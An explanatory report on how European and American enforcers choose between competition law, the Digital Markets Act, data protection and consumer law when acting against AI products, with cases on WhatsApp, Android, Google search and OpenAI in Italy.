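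| Section 5 | For deception, a claim likely to mislead on something that matters; for unfairness, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | Yes, by court injunction | Months if the firm settles, years if it fights | Usually none for a first breach; $53,088 per violation of an FTC order or rule (2025 rate) |

### Penalty ceilings for the phone maker

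Suppose that €10 billion of the phone maker's €50 billion turnover comes from the EU countries where it misled customers. Its ceilings would then be:

| Instrument | Calculation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| DMA, repeat breach | 20% × €50 billion | €10 billion |
| Article 102, or DMA first breach | 10% × €50 billion | €5 billion |
| AI Act, banned practice | 7% × €50 billion | €3.5 billion |
| DSA | 6% × €50 billion | €3 billion |
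| GDPR, serious breach | 4% × €50 billion | €2 billion |
| AI Act, most other breaches | 3% × €50 billion | €1.5 billion |
| Consumer law, coordinated case | 4% × €10 billion | €400 million |

Under the DMA, the Commission can also charge a gatekeeper up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to obey a decision. The phone maker takes in about €137 million a day, so it would pay up to €6.85 million a day, or €2.5 billion over a year.

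Under Section 5, the phone maker would normally pay no civil penalty for a first deception. If it broke an FTC order on a million phones and a court counted each phone as a violation, the theoretical total would be about $53 billion, but the court would have to consider the firm's ability to pay.

The highest maximum fine rarely decides which law an enforcer uses, because authorities seldom impose fines close to the maximum. Under the DMA, the Commission must weigh the gravity, duration and recurrence of the breach, and its first fines, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta in 2025, were far below 1% of either company's turnover. If an enforcer thinks €500 million is the right fine for the phone maker, every European law in the calculation except consumer law allows a fine that large. The choice then depends on which breach the enforcer can prove and what it can order under each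 law.

A very low cap on fines is a better reason not to use a law. Italy caps ordinary consumer-law fines at €10 million, which is 0.02% of the phone maker's turnover. A firm could treat that as a cost of doing business, so the effect of an Italian case would depend on the order to change the set-up screen.

### Territory, staff, courts and politics

Territory determines which authority can act and how far its order reaches. De Gregorio and Vicinanza note that under competition and consumer law, an authority has power over any firm that offers its service in that authority's country. If the phone maker had its European headquarters in Dublin, the Italian consumer authority could still act on the set-up screen in Italy, but the Irish data protection authority would lead on the recordings. The Italian order would apply only in Italy, while a Commission decision would cover the whole EU.

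Staff and expertise matter because the phone maker knows its own software better than any regulator does. It may claim that opening the wake word to rivals would let them eavesdrop, and the enforcer has to test that claim. In a DMA case, the Commission can demand access to algorithms and test data, have the firm explain them, and bring in outside experts or national officials. These powers help only if the Commission has people who understand the answers. Countries spread their specialists differently. Spain has one authority for competition law, the DSA and audiovisual rules, while Germany and Belgium divide audiovisual supervision among their regions.

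An enforcer also weighs the risk of losing in court, because a defeat can undo years of work. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion under Article 102. An EU court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2024. Courts have interpreted Article 102 for decades, so an enforcer can at least predict what they will require. Under the DMA it has less to prove but fewer judgments to rely on.

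Political exposure affects whether a case reaches a decision. The Commission enforces digital law while also negotiating trade with the United States, home to most gatekeepers. The American ambassador has already linked regulation to Europe's access to AI. EU law, by contrast, requires data protection authorities to be independent of their governments. Consumer law is harder to present as an attack on American firms because it binds local shops as well as foreign technology companies. Political exposure can matter when an enforcer chooses between two laws that fit well, but it does not justify choosing one that fits poorly.

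### Overlap between enforcers

An enforcer must also consider what other authorities will do. Scholars of American administrative law have studied this problem for decades because Congress often gives several agencies power over the same subject. Jacob Gersen set out the main concepts in a 2007 article on overlapping and underlapping jurisdiction and returned to them in a later chapter (Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, is the working-paper version).

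Gersen explains that a legislature sharing out power decides whether to give it to one agency or several, and whether to cover all or only part of a field. Jurisdictions overlap when two agencies can regulate the same conduct, and underlap when neither can. In Europe, the Commission and 27 national authorities overlap under Article 102, while companion apps that fall outside the DSA show an underlap in the duty to assess risks to the public. Gersen notes that doubt about whether both agencies have power is close to doubt about whether either does. An authority unsure of its powers may not know whether it is duplicating a case or filling a gap.

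Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, reject the usual word "redundancy" because it suggests that agencies do the same job. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce American competition law, but the Department of Justice can seek criminal penalties, while the Federal Trade Commission tends to seek orders about future conduct. The phone maker's regulators also share a defendant but have different remedies.

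The case for overlap is that a second enforcer can catch what the first one misses. Gersen compares this with a jumbo jet, which can usually land safely after one engine fails. If two enforcers each miss 30% of violations and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% (0.3 × 0.3) will be missed by both. But if they rely on the same complaints and the same experts, they will tend to miss the same cases, and the share missed by both will rise towards 30%.

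Freeman and Rossi give the example of an offshore oil rig, where a Coast Guard inspection might find a danger that the drilling regulator had missed. They also report the argument that companies find it harder to win over several agencies than one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Underappreciated Dilemmas of Overlapping Financial Regulations* (2018) adds an argument from finance that lawmakers who are unsure which rule will work should adopt several, as an investor diversifies. That applies well to AI, where lawmakers have repeatedly written categories before the products existed.

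The case against overlap is that officials react to one another. If each authority expects the other to act, both may do less. Suppose each relaxes until it misses 55% of violations. Together they miss about 30% (0.55 × 0.55), no better than one diligent authority and at greater cost. Gersen describes a formal model by the political scientist Michael Ting in which this free-riding is worst when the agencies already share the legislature's aims. Overlap helps more when they do not, because one agency's choices can pull policy back towards those aims. Marisam (2011), in *Duplicative Delegations*, found that American overlaps are mostly unintended, and Freeman and Rossi cite it for the argument that agencies most often respond to overlap by leaving the matter alone.

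Agencies can also fight over a case. De Gregorio and Vicinanza describe two Italian examples. The consumer authority penalised Meta over its explanations of service interruptions and TikTok over harmful content shown to minors, but the national DSA regulator considered both matters to be within its own powers. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes a court battle over jurisdiction between the US federal energy and commodity-futures regulators. But agencies do not always want more power. Gersen points out that the US Environmental Protection Agency once insisted that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases.

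The opposite risk to neglect is that several authorities pursue one firm over the same events. The firm may face repeated requests for evidence and several fines, although EU law limits double punishment. The public also loses out when a second team merely repeats the first team's work, because that team could be investigating another firm.

Freeman and Rossi prefer coordination to merging agencies because mergers are seldom politically possible and can lose the benefits of overlap. De Gregorio and Vicinanza make a similar point about Europe, where authorities have networks for each law but much weaker arrangements across laws. The American evidence comes mainly from other industries and from formal models, so it cannot settle how many enforcers an AI firm should have. It does suggest that a second authority should act when it can prove or order something the first cannot, or when the first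 is doing nothing.

### Signs of a bad choice

A law may be the wrong choice if the enforcer has to stretch a duty past its text. If the Commission attacked the phone maker's wake word under the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation, it would have to argue that an inconvenient design was likely to cause significant harm, and the phone maker could expect to win in court. An older definition can cover a new product without being stretched, as the designation of ChatGPT showed. The enforcer can check for a stretch by trying to describe the breach in the provision's own language without inventing an extra duty.

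Another sign is a remedy that doesn't address the harm. A GDPR order might make the phone maker ask permission before it trains on recordings, and most users might agree. The authority would have won its case, but rival assistants still couldn't use the wake word. If the exclusion of rivals was the main problem, the authority picked the wrong law or should have left that part to the Commission.

A case can also outlast the market it was meant to protect. The Commission took more than six and a half years, from November 2010 to June 2017, to decide its competition case over Google's shopping service. A case that long, opened when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, would end in mid-2029. A slow case can still be justified if it sets a precedent or supports claims for damages, but an enforcer that wants to keep rival assistants in the market needs an interim order or a faster instrument.

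## Choosing between competition law and the Digital Markets Act

In 2026 the European Commission acted under different laws to open two products to rival AI assistants. It ordered Meta under Article 102 to readmit assistants to WhatsApp, and it told Google under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) how to open Android phones to them. The Commission could consider the DMA in both cases because Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are gatekeepers, and WhatsApp and Android are core platform services. However, a DMA duty matched the conduct only in Google's case.

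### How Meta closed WhatsApp to rivals

Companies exchange messages with WhatsApp users through Meta's interface, the WhatsApp for Business API. Meta built it for firms such as travel agents that want to answer customers, and in May 2022 opened it to businesses of every size. Makers of AI assistants saw that people would chat with an assistant inside an app they already used. According to *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026), which is based on the full text of the Commission's decision, the start-up assistant Luzia arrived in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. OpenAI reported that 50 million people were using ChatGPT this way (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*).

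On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms to bar general-purpose assistants from the interface. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to those already on the interface. After that date, Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant left in the app.

The Commission opened its case on 4 December 2025. On 9 February 2026 it sent Meta a statement of objections, the formal document that sets out the case against a company, and said that it might impose interim measures. Meta replied on 2 March. Two days later it lifted the ban but began to charge the makers of assistants between €0.0490 and €0.1323 for each message their assistants sent, depending on the country. At those rates, an assistant that sent one user ten replies a day would cost its maker between €14.70 and €39.69 over a 30-day month. Few companies could pay that for people who use a free assistant,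 and the Commission concluded that the fee shut rivals out as effectively as the ban had.

The Commission sent Meta further objections on 15 April. Meta then offered a month of free access, starting on 13 May, while the two sides discussed binding promises that might settle the matter, but they did not reach a settlement. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to bring back, within five working days, the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free replies. The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties.

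### What the Commission found

Kirkwood cites a review for the Commission in which several interviewees, including a Commission case manager, called the Article 102 test for interim measures excessively burdensome because it requires a risk of serious and irreparable harm. The Commission published its reasoning in the WhatsApp case on 20 October 2026.

The finding of dominance was the most conventional part. WhatsApp has a very large number of European users, and people need the app their contacts use. A user who prefers another app gains little by switching alone, so new messaging services find it hard to enter the market. The law firm Steptoe explains that the Commission relied on these network effects to treat WhatsApp as an important route to consumers for other digital services, including AI.

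The finding of abuse was novel, because under EU law even a dominant firm may usually refuse to share its infrastructure with rivals. The leading judgment is *Bronner* (1998), about an Austrian newspaper publisher that would not deliver a competitor's paper through its home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that such a refusal is abusive only under strict conditions, one of which is that the infrastructure is indispensable, meaning that rivals have no actual or potential substitute for it.

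The Court relaxed this rule in its *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025. Google had refused to make its in-car system work with an app for charging electric vehicles. The Court held that an enforcer need not prove that access is indispensable when a dominant firm has developed a platform for others to use. It treated the access Google had already given other apps as evidence of that purpose.

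In the WhatsApp case the Commission followed *Android Auto*. Because Meta had developed the interface for other businesses and given them access, the Commission decided that "access does not need to be indispensable". It asked instead whether Meta had departed from competition on the merits and whether its conduct was capable of excluding rivals. Schrepel analysed 676 Commission decisions and found no other that cites *Android Auto*. In earlier cases, going back to 1974, about dominant firms that cut off an existing customer, the Commission and the courts weighed the history of supply within the strict test, whereas in the WhatsApp case the Commission used that history to decide which test applied.

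Meta would therefore have been in a stronger legal position if it had never let the assistants onto WhatsApp, which gives other dominant firms a reason to keep new interfaces closed. The Commission answered that Meta had already invested and decided to open the interface, so it could no longer argue that access would weaken its incentives. This is a good answer for WhatsApp, but it is less convincing for companies that have yet to decide whether to let outsiders in.

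The finding of irreparable harm depends on a forecast that the firms that reach users early may become very hard to displace, because assistants improve with use and people settle into habits. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president for competition, warned that the market could tip towards a few winners before the investigation ended (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Steptoe notes that the Broadcom order of 2019 had already established that gradual damage can qualify as irreparable harm. The forecast is more convincing for a small company that relies on WhatsApp than for OpenAI, whose ChatGPT already had a very large European audience of its own. But the legal test is damage to competition in the market, and the small companies are part of that competition.

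Meta argued that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that they strained its systems, and that the fee had restored real access. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reported that the Commission rejected all three arguments.

Meta's complaint about the price is harder to dismiss. It called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Some of the companies that benefit are among the richest in the industry, and Ribera acknowledged that half of the complainants were American AI firms. Schrepel found no earlier Article 102 order in which the Commission had set a price of zero. Meta had charged nothing for the assistants' replies since November 2024, so the free period that the Commission restored had lasted less than a year. The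 order can extend it by three years.

The Commission's choice has a practical explanation, since it would have had to study Meta's costs to set a fair fee, and an interim order leaves little time for that. Ribera stressed that Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing. The Commission has not said what fee, if any, would be lawful, and it will probably have to decide that in the main case.

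### The appeal and the question of indispensability

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. Ferrari and Hirst (2026), in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*, described the case as a test of the Commission's rare use of interim measures. A Commission order stays in force during an appeal unless the court suspends it.

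The court has suspended interim measures before. In 2001 the Commission imposed them on IMS Health, a company that sells data on medicine sales. Within months the court suspended them because it had serious doubts about the Commission's legal assessment and did not think the harm was irreparable. The Commission eventually withdrew them. Steptoe expects Meta to argue similarly that there was no urgency and no sign of a tipping point. The order against Meta is easier to defend in one respect, because it restores something Meta had offered.

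Whatever happens on appeal, the Commission must still prove the main case to the full standard. Steptoe, writing soon after the order, thought one decisive question would be whether WhatsApp access was indispensable to rival assistants. The text published in October suggests that the Commission does not intend to prove that access was indispensable. It will argue that *Android Auto* governs the case and that it only has to show that Meta's conduct could exclude rivals.

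The EU courts may see it differently, because the limits of *Android Auto* are unsettled. In April 2026 an advocate general, who advises the Court of Justice, said that *Bronner* could still apply in a case about a publicly financed gas pipeline. The Court had not ruled when Schrepel wrote in November. If judges applied *Bronner* to WhatsApp, the Commission would be in difficulty, because assistants also reach people through their own apps and websites. Meta has said from the start that the WhatsApp interface is not a key distribution channel for them. An authority that wants to copy this case should therefore check first whether the firm built its platform for outsiders and how long it had given them access.

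Another problem is that the Commission's investigations into breaches of competition law take almost four years on average, according to a study for the Commission that Kirkwood cites. Four years from December 2025 would be December 2029, half a year after the interim order expires. Ribera hopes to finish sooner. The Commission can also renew an interim order that is still necessary, but it would have to justify the free price again.

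### Why the Digital Markets Act did not fit

Under the DMA, the Commission can enforce only the duties listed in Articles 5, 6 and 7. Several of these come close to what Meta did. Article 7 requires a gatekeeper to let other messaging services connect to its own, so that their users can message each other. Steptoe points out that this duty concerns rival communications providers and does not oblige Meta to admit AI assistants to a business interface. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to share the features that its own services use, but it applies to operating systems and virtual assistants. Article 6(12) requires fair conditions of access for businesses, but it covers only app stores, search engines and social networks, and WhatsApp is designated as another type of service.

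The gap also prevented the Commission from using the DMA's own interim measures. Article 24 sets an easier test of harm than competition law, because damage to users is enough. But the Commission must also find, at first sight, a breach of Article 5, 6 or 7, which it cannot do if none of them contains a matching duty. Under Regulation 1/2003 the Commission must instead find a breach of Article 102, whose broad ban on abuse is not limited to a list of duties.

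The Commission could have tried to close the gap by extending the fair-access duty to messaging apps. The DMA allows it to extend some duties in this way, but only after a market investigation, which may take 18 months. By then Meta AI might have been WhatsApp's only general-purpose assistant for well over a year.

The law firm Hausfeld suggests a different explanation in *Reaching tipping point*. It thinks the Commission may have preferred its antitrust powers to the more deliberative DMA because the apparent breach was serious and speed was needed. Urgency explains why the Commission wanted an interim order, but it explains the choice of law less well, because the DMA has interim powers too.

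### The Digital Markets Act route against Google

Google's assistant, Gemini, can use Android phone functions that rival assistants can use only partly or not at all. Article 6(7) of the DMA covers this problem almost exactly, since it requires Google to give other companies free and effective access to the same features. On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened specification proceedings to decide what this duty meant for AI services.

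In specification proceedings, the Commission tells a gatekeeper its preliminary view of what compliance requires, hears the gatekeeper and others, and should adopt a binding decision within six months. It does not accuse the gatekeeper of a breach or impose a fine at this stage. If the gatekeeper then ignores the decision, the Commission can open a non-compliance case, with the usual DMA penalties.

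The Commission met the deadline, ordering Google on 16 July 2026 to give competing assistants equal access to features on Android devices. Google has until 1 August 2027 to carry out most of the measures. According to Hausfeld, the Commission reasoned that assistants are becoming a main way for people to use their phones and that Google's strength in mobile devices made Gemini "uniquely placed to become the leading AI offering". Under the DMA, the Commission did not have to prove that Gemini would take the lead. Google's objections about privacy and security mainly concern how the DMA fits with other duties.

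The second set of proceedings concerned search data. Search engines learn from what users search for, which results they see and which ones they click, so a newcomer with few users struggles to improve. Article 6(11) requires Google to share this data, in anonymised form, with other search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The Commission also had to consider whether chatbot makers were entitled to it. According to Schrepel, both sets of proceedings ended in July 2026 in decisions that price access to Google's services.

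EU lawmakers had already settled much of the pricing question in the DMA, which requires free access to Android features and allows a fair fee for search data. The Commission therefore did not have to defend a price of zero against Google as something new, as it must now do against Meta.

### Speed, proof and remedy side by side

| | WhatsApp: interim order under Article 102 | Android: specification decision under the DMA |
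|---|---|---|
| Proceedings opened | 4 December 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Decision | 9 June 2026, after 187 days | 16 July 2026, after 170 days |
| Deadline for the firm | Five working days | 1 August 2027 for most measures |
| From opening to deadline | 194 days | 551 days |
| What the Commission had to show | At first sight, dominance and abuse; an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition | That Google is a gatekeeper for Android, and what equal access requires |
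| Remedy | Return to the terms in force before 15 October 2025 | New access to features that Google's own assistant uses |
| Price | Free for now; lawful fee undecided | Free under the DMA itself |
| Still open | Whether Meta broke the law, any fine, and the appeal | Whether Google complies |

The DMA decision on Google was 17 days quicker than the competition decision on Meta, yet rivals may have to wait almost a year longer for results because the remedies differ. Meta had let assistants in before and could do so again by changing its terms. Google has to build new access, test it on many kinds of phone and document it for developers. Competition law would not have made that engineering faster. In *Android Auto* the Court accepted that a dominant firm may need a reasonable period to develop a technical solution and may charge for that solution.

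An interim order works well against a firm that has just withdrawn something, because the enforcer can describe the remedy in one sentence and check it in a day. It works much less well against a firm that never offered access, because the Commission would have to design the access quickly, and the firm could reasonably object that it was being asked to build a product before anyone had shown that it broke the law. The DMA is better for that situation if it contains a matching duty.

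The Android decision settles what Google must do, whereas the order against Meta is temporary. If Meta wins its case, it may again charge the assistants or remove them, which is a risk for any start-up that builds its business on WhatsApp today.

### Publishers' content in Google's AI answers

Google now answers many searches with AI-written text based on other people's web pages. Readers satisfied with the answer may never visit those pages. Publishers could refuse to supply Google with material, but many depend on visitors from Google Search. The Commission opened an Article 102 investigation into this arrangement on 9 December 2025, five days after it opened the WhatsApp case.

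The Commission is examining whether Google uses publishers' content for its AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in search. It is also investigating YouTube, where people who upload videos must let Google use them to train AI models, while YouTube's terms prohibit rival developers from using the videos this way. The Commission is concerned that Google imposes unfair terms on the people who make the content and gives itself an advantage over other AI companies.

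Less than a month earlier, the Commission had used the DMA to investigate Google's policy of demoting news publishers' sites that carry content from commercial partners. Schrepel and de Boiscuillé (2026), in *Questioning the Digital Markets Act’s Legality*, explain that the Commission relied on the DMA's ban on self-preferencing in rankings and its requirement that Google treat businesses fairly in search. Both rules concern how Google ranks and admits websites, which is what the publishers were complaining about.

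The AI investigation has a weaker link to the DMA. The Act stops a gatekeeper from using its business customers' non-public data to compete with them, but published articles are public. It does not require a gatekeeper to get publishers' permission before summarising their work, or to pay them. The Commission could perhaps have argued under Article 6(12) that Google makes AI use of publishers' work an unfair condition of access to search, but that article does not cover video platforms such as YouTube. Article 102 bans unfair trading conditions in general and lets the Commission examine search and YouTube in one case.

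Dominance in search should not be hard to prove, since the Commission found in its earlier case over Google's shopping service that Google had more than 90% of general search in most European countries. Unfairness will be harder to prove, because the Commission has to say what a publisher's content is worth to an AI answer and which part of the value comes from Google, and no established method exists for that. Restoring an earlier arrangement, as in the WhatsApp case, would also be difficult, since Google has built AI answers into the search page. Publishers may wait years for a result, because the DMA's 12-month target does not apply to competition cases.

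### Whether the two laws have become interchangeable

Schrepel and de Boiscuillé claim that the DMA and Article 102 have become functionally interchangeable. They argue that both laws target the same firms for the same conduct and differ only in procedure, although the Commission presented the DMA as a complement to competition law.

Schrepel and de Boiscuillé argue that the first two fines under the DMA, in April 2025, punished conduct that competition law could already reach. Apple was fined under both laws for stopping app developers from telling users about cheaper offers. Meta had made users of Facebook and Instagram choose between paying and letting it combine their data. Schrepel and de Boiscuillé compare this with older cases about customers who accepted a dominant firm's terms because they had no real choice. They see the Android proceedings in the same way. In 2004 the Commission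 ordered Microsoft to share the information that rivals needed to work with Windows, so they think the DMA duty applied to Android only turns an old idea into a standing rule.

Conversely, they argue that the Commission could have brought its recent Article 102 cases under the DMA if the conduct had come later. In November 2024 it fined Meta €797.7 million for tying its classified-advertising service, Marketplace, to Facebook and for using rival advertisers' data. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising exchange. The DMA has rules against self-preferencing and the use of business customers' data.

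The first half of this argument is strong. After *Android Auto*, the Commission could probably have pursued Google's treatment of rival assistants under Article 102, since Google built Android for other companies' apps. An Article 102 case would have taken longer and required proof of dominance and likely anticompetitive effects, but the complaint would have been the same.

The second half is weaker. The WhatsApp case began long after gatekeepers' duties took effect in March 2024 and concerned a designated service, yet the Commission could not have brought it under the DMA without stretching a duty. The publishers' case has the same difficulty, at least for YouTube. Schrepel and de Boiscuillé also list Microsoft's 2025 promise to sell Office without the Teams chat service, but the Commission had designated only two Microsoft products, Windows and LinkedIn. They concede that Article 102 also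 covers firms and services outside the DMA, but reply that in practice the two laws overlap almost completely in digital markets. The AI cases suggest that the overlap is smaller. Competition law is slower, but it can do most of what the DMA does as well as things the DMA cannot.

Differences in procedure also matter to an enforcer. Under Article 102, a firm can defend itself by showing that its conduct could not exclude rivals or was justified. Most of those defences are unavailable under the DMA, so even when both laws could lead to the same order, the enforcer's chance of obtaining it and the time it takes can differ greatly.

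Schrepel and de Boiscuillé also question the DMA's constitutional validity. The EU adopted the DMA under Article 114 of the Treaty, which allows it to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. They argue that if the DMA is really competition law under another name, lawmakers chose the wrong legal basis and the Act may be invalid. If an EU court agreed, decisions such as the Android one could fall, while the WhatsApp order has a separate legal basis. An enforcer might see that as a small reason to prefer Article 102 where both laws fit. The WhatsApp case helps the DMA's defenders a little, because it shows that the Act has limits that competition law lacks.

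Other scholars want enforcers to use the overlap between the two laws. Kirkwood cites Carla Farinhas, who wants competition law and the DMA to work alongside each other, and Simonetta Vezzoso, who has called for using several toolkits at once. In 2024 the Commission similarly promised to "use all tools at its disposal" in generative AI, as quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*. This view fits the AI cases better than the claim that the two laws are interchangeable. In the market for AI assistants, the Commission has so far avoided duplicate cases by using each law against a different company.

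### How American antitrust law reached generative AI

American enforcers have no equivalent of the DMA, and they reached generative AI through an antitrust case about search. In October 2020 the Department of Justice sued Google under the Sherman Act, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Google had paid companies such as Apple billions of dollars a year to make it the default search engine on their devices.

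Chatbots played little part in the trial, but they were central when the judge heard arguments about remedies in spring 2025, because people had begun asking ChatGPT questions they would once have typed into Google. Google argued that this new competition made harsh remedies unnecessary. The government answered that Google could use the same contracts to win the market for AI assistants.

Mehta accepted part of each argument in September 2025. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies now had the money and technology to challenge Google. But he barred Google from exclusive contracts for its Gemini app as well as for search. He also ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors and to supply them with search results. Google may still pay for default placement, but in December he limited those deals to one year.

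An American court that has found a violation may also forbid closely related conduct, so that the firm cannot repeat the violation in a neighbouring market. Mehta used this power to impose the Gemini restrictions, although he had not found that Google had a monopoly in chatbots. The restrictions did not need a new law, but the government first had to win a case about search, which took almost four years. The court could not have imposed such restrictions on an AI company without an established monopoly.

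The method would help little in a case like WhatsApp. American courts rarely force a firm to deal with its rivals. In 2021 a federal judge dismissed claims by a group of states that Facebook had broken antitrust law by denying competitors access to its programming interfaces. Courts make an exception for a monopolist that ends an earlier, profitable arrangement, but they apply it narrowly. Since Meta charged nothing for the assistants' replies, an American plaintiff would struggle to show that the arrangement had been profitable, although the same history of free access helped the Commission in Europe.

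Both the EU and the United States have now required Google to share search data. The European duty applies to Google as a gatekeeper and does not depend on proof of past wrongdoing. The American duty lasts six years and depends on the August 2024 finding of monopoly. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Judge Mehta to suspend the data-sharing duties during the appeal. The Department of Justice and a group of states also appealed in February. If the appeal court overturned the finding of monopoly, the limits on Gemini would end too.

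## Choosing between data protection and consumer law in Europe

Competition law and the DMA protect rivals and business customers. When an AI product harms its users or people whose data went into it, European authorities usually turn to data protection or consumer law. Both often apply to the same conduct, because a company that misuses personal data has rarely explained clearly what it is doing.

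### Three complaints under two laws

Three complaints recur in the European cases about chatbots: the developer trained its model on personal data, the chatbot gives false answers, and children can use it too easily.

A developer that trains a model on web pages also collects the names, opinions and photographs on them. Most developers rely on legitimate interests, a legal ground under the GDPR that does not require consent. The developer must have a lawful aim and need the data to achieve it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh that aim. Under consumer law, the breach is misleading consumers, not the training itself. An authority has to show that the company hid or misdescribed its use of data in a way likely to change a consumer's decision, such as whether to sign up.

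The Italian Competition Authority (AGCM), which also enforces consumer law, used that law against Facebook in 2018. It fined the company for inviting people to join a free service without making clear that it used their data commercially, and the Italian courts upheld that finding. This approach works only for customers. Someone who has never used ChatGPT may have personal data in its training set, but has made no decision that OpenAI could have distorted.

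The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. That helps a man if a chatbot invents a criminal record for him, but not a patient if it tells her the wrong dose of a medicine. Consumer law covers wrong answers on any subject. But the breach is usually the failure to warn users, so a company can comply by warning them, even if its chatbot is often wrong.

Age checks come under the GDPR because a company must take measures suited to the risks of its data use and build them into the product. An authority can base a case on a missing safeguard. Under consumer law, an authority can judge a practice by its likely effect on an average child instead of an average adult, as AGCM did with TikTok. But it has to identify a commercial practice, such as describing an app as suitable for teenagers when nothing keeps younger children out.

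### Italy's block and fine against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected to the lack of information about training, the lack of a legal ground for processing the data, ChatGPT's false statements about people and the absence of age checks. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy, where the service had 1.8 million monthly users.

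On 11 April the Garante offered to lift the order on nine conditions, listed in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI had to explain its training to users and non-users, let both object to it, and correct false personal data or delete it if correction was technically impossible. It had to rely on consent or legitimate interests, rather than its contract with users, to justify training on their data. It also had to ask users their age, plan a stronger age check, and run an information campaign in the Italian media.

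By 28 April, OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions. It had chosen legitimate interests as its legal basis, published an explanation, and created forms for objecting and requesting deletion. It was still researching how to correct false statements. The temporary stop had produced these changes in about four weeks, largely because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back.

The final decision took until November 2024, and the Garante announced it on 20 December. The fine of €15 million was about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023 and had three parts:

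| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| No proof of a legal ground before training began, poor information, and no age checks | €9 million |
| Failure to notify the Garante of the March 2023 data leak | €320,000 |
| Failure to run the information campaign as ordered | €5.68 million |

The Garante penalised OpenAI over training because the company could not show that it had chosen a legal ground before it started. The Garante did not rule that a developer may never train on public data. More than a third of the fine concerned the campaign, for which OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview and advertisements without first agreeing the content with the Garante. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on television, radio, in newspapers and online.

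### The lead authority and the Rome judgment

Under the GDPR's lead-authority system, the regulator in the country of a company's main or only EU establishment runs cross-border cases. It sends the other authorities concerned a draft decision, and their objections can change the result. PPC Land reports that in 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between the authorities, made the Irish regulator raise its planned fine on WhatsApp. The final fine was €225 million.

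A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so the authority of every country where it has users can act. Where there is a lead authority, the others can handle a case only if it concerns just their own country or the lead authority declines it. They can also take urgent provisional measures in their own territory for up to three months.

OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. It registered an Irish company on 24 March 2023, and the Irish Data Protection Commission recognised that company as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had sent OpenAI its formal charges. In response, the Garante kept the breaches it considered finished and sent the complaint about false statements to the Irish regulator because that breach was continuing.

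OpenAI challenged the decision, and in March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

The court relied on a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion on companies that set up in the EU while a case is under way. Under that opinion, the case passes to the new lead authority unless another authority has already made a final decision. The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing breaches, since the board had written that the question arose "mainly" for those. The court took "mainly" to mean that the rule could also cover finished breaches. It added that a court should not have to examine the merits of a case to find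 out who may bring it. The court also noted that other national authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) criticises this reasoning. An authority leads because the company is established in its country, and in their view the Irish regulator may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI was established in Ireland. If so, no authority could punish what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT. The law firm ADVANT Nctm disagrees in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), saying the case has only moved to the Irish regulator, which it expects to deal with the alleged breaches.

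The 2019 opinion supports ADVANT Nctm's reading, because it provides for the case to continue before the new lead authority. But the opinion is not binding, and only a decision from Dublin or a ruling by the Court of Justice would settle the point. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the annulled decision was the only final one in Europe about ChatGPT's launch, so none now stands.

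The judgment gives a foreign AI company a reason to open an EU office as soon as an investigation begins, and to choose the country carefully. A national authority facing such a company has to finish its investigation quickly or involve the likely lead authority from the start. The Garante had almost eleven months between the registration of OpenAI's Irish company and its recognition in Dublin.

### Replika

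Replika is an AI companion app. Its American developer, Luka, had no EU establishment, so the Garante did not face the problem it met with OpenAI. On 2 February 2023, the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It was concerned that the companion gave children unsuitable replies and could harm emotionally fragile people, and that the app had no age check. It also found that Luka had no valid legal ground for processing children's data, because Luka relied on a contract that children could not legally make.

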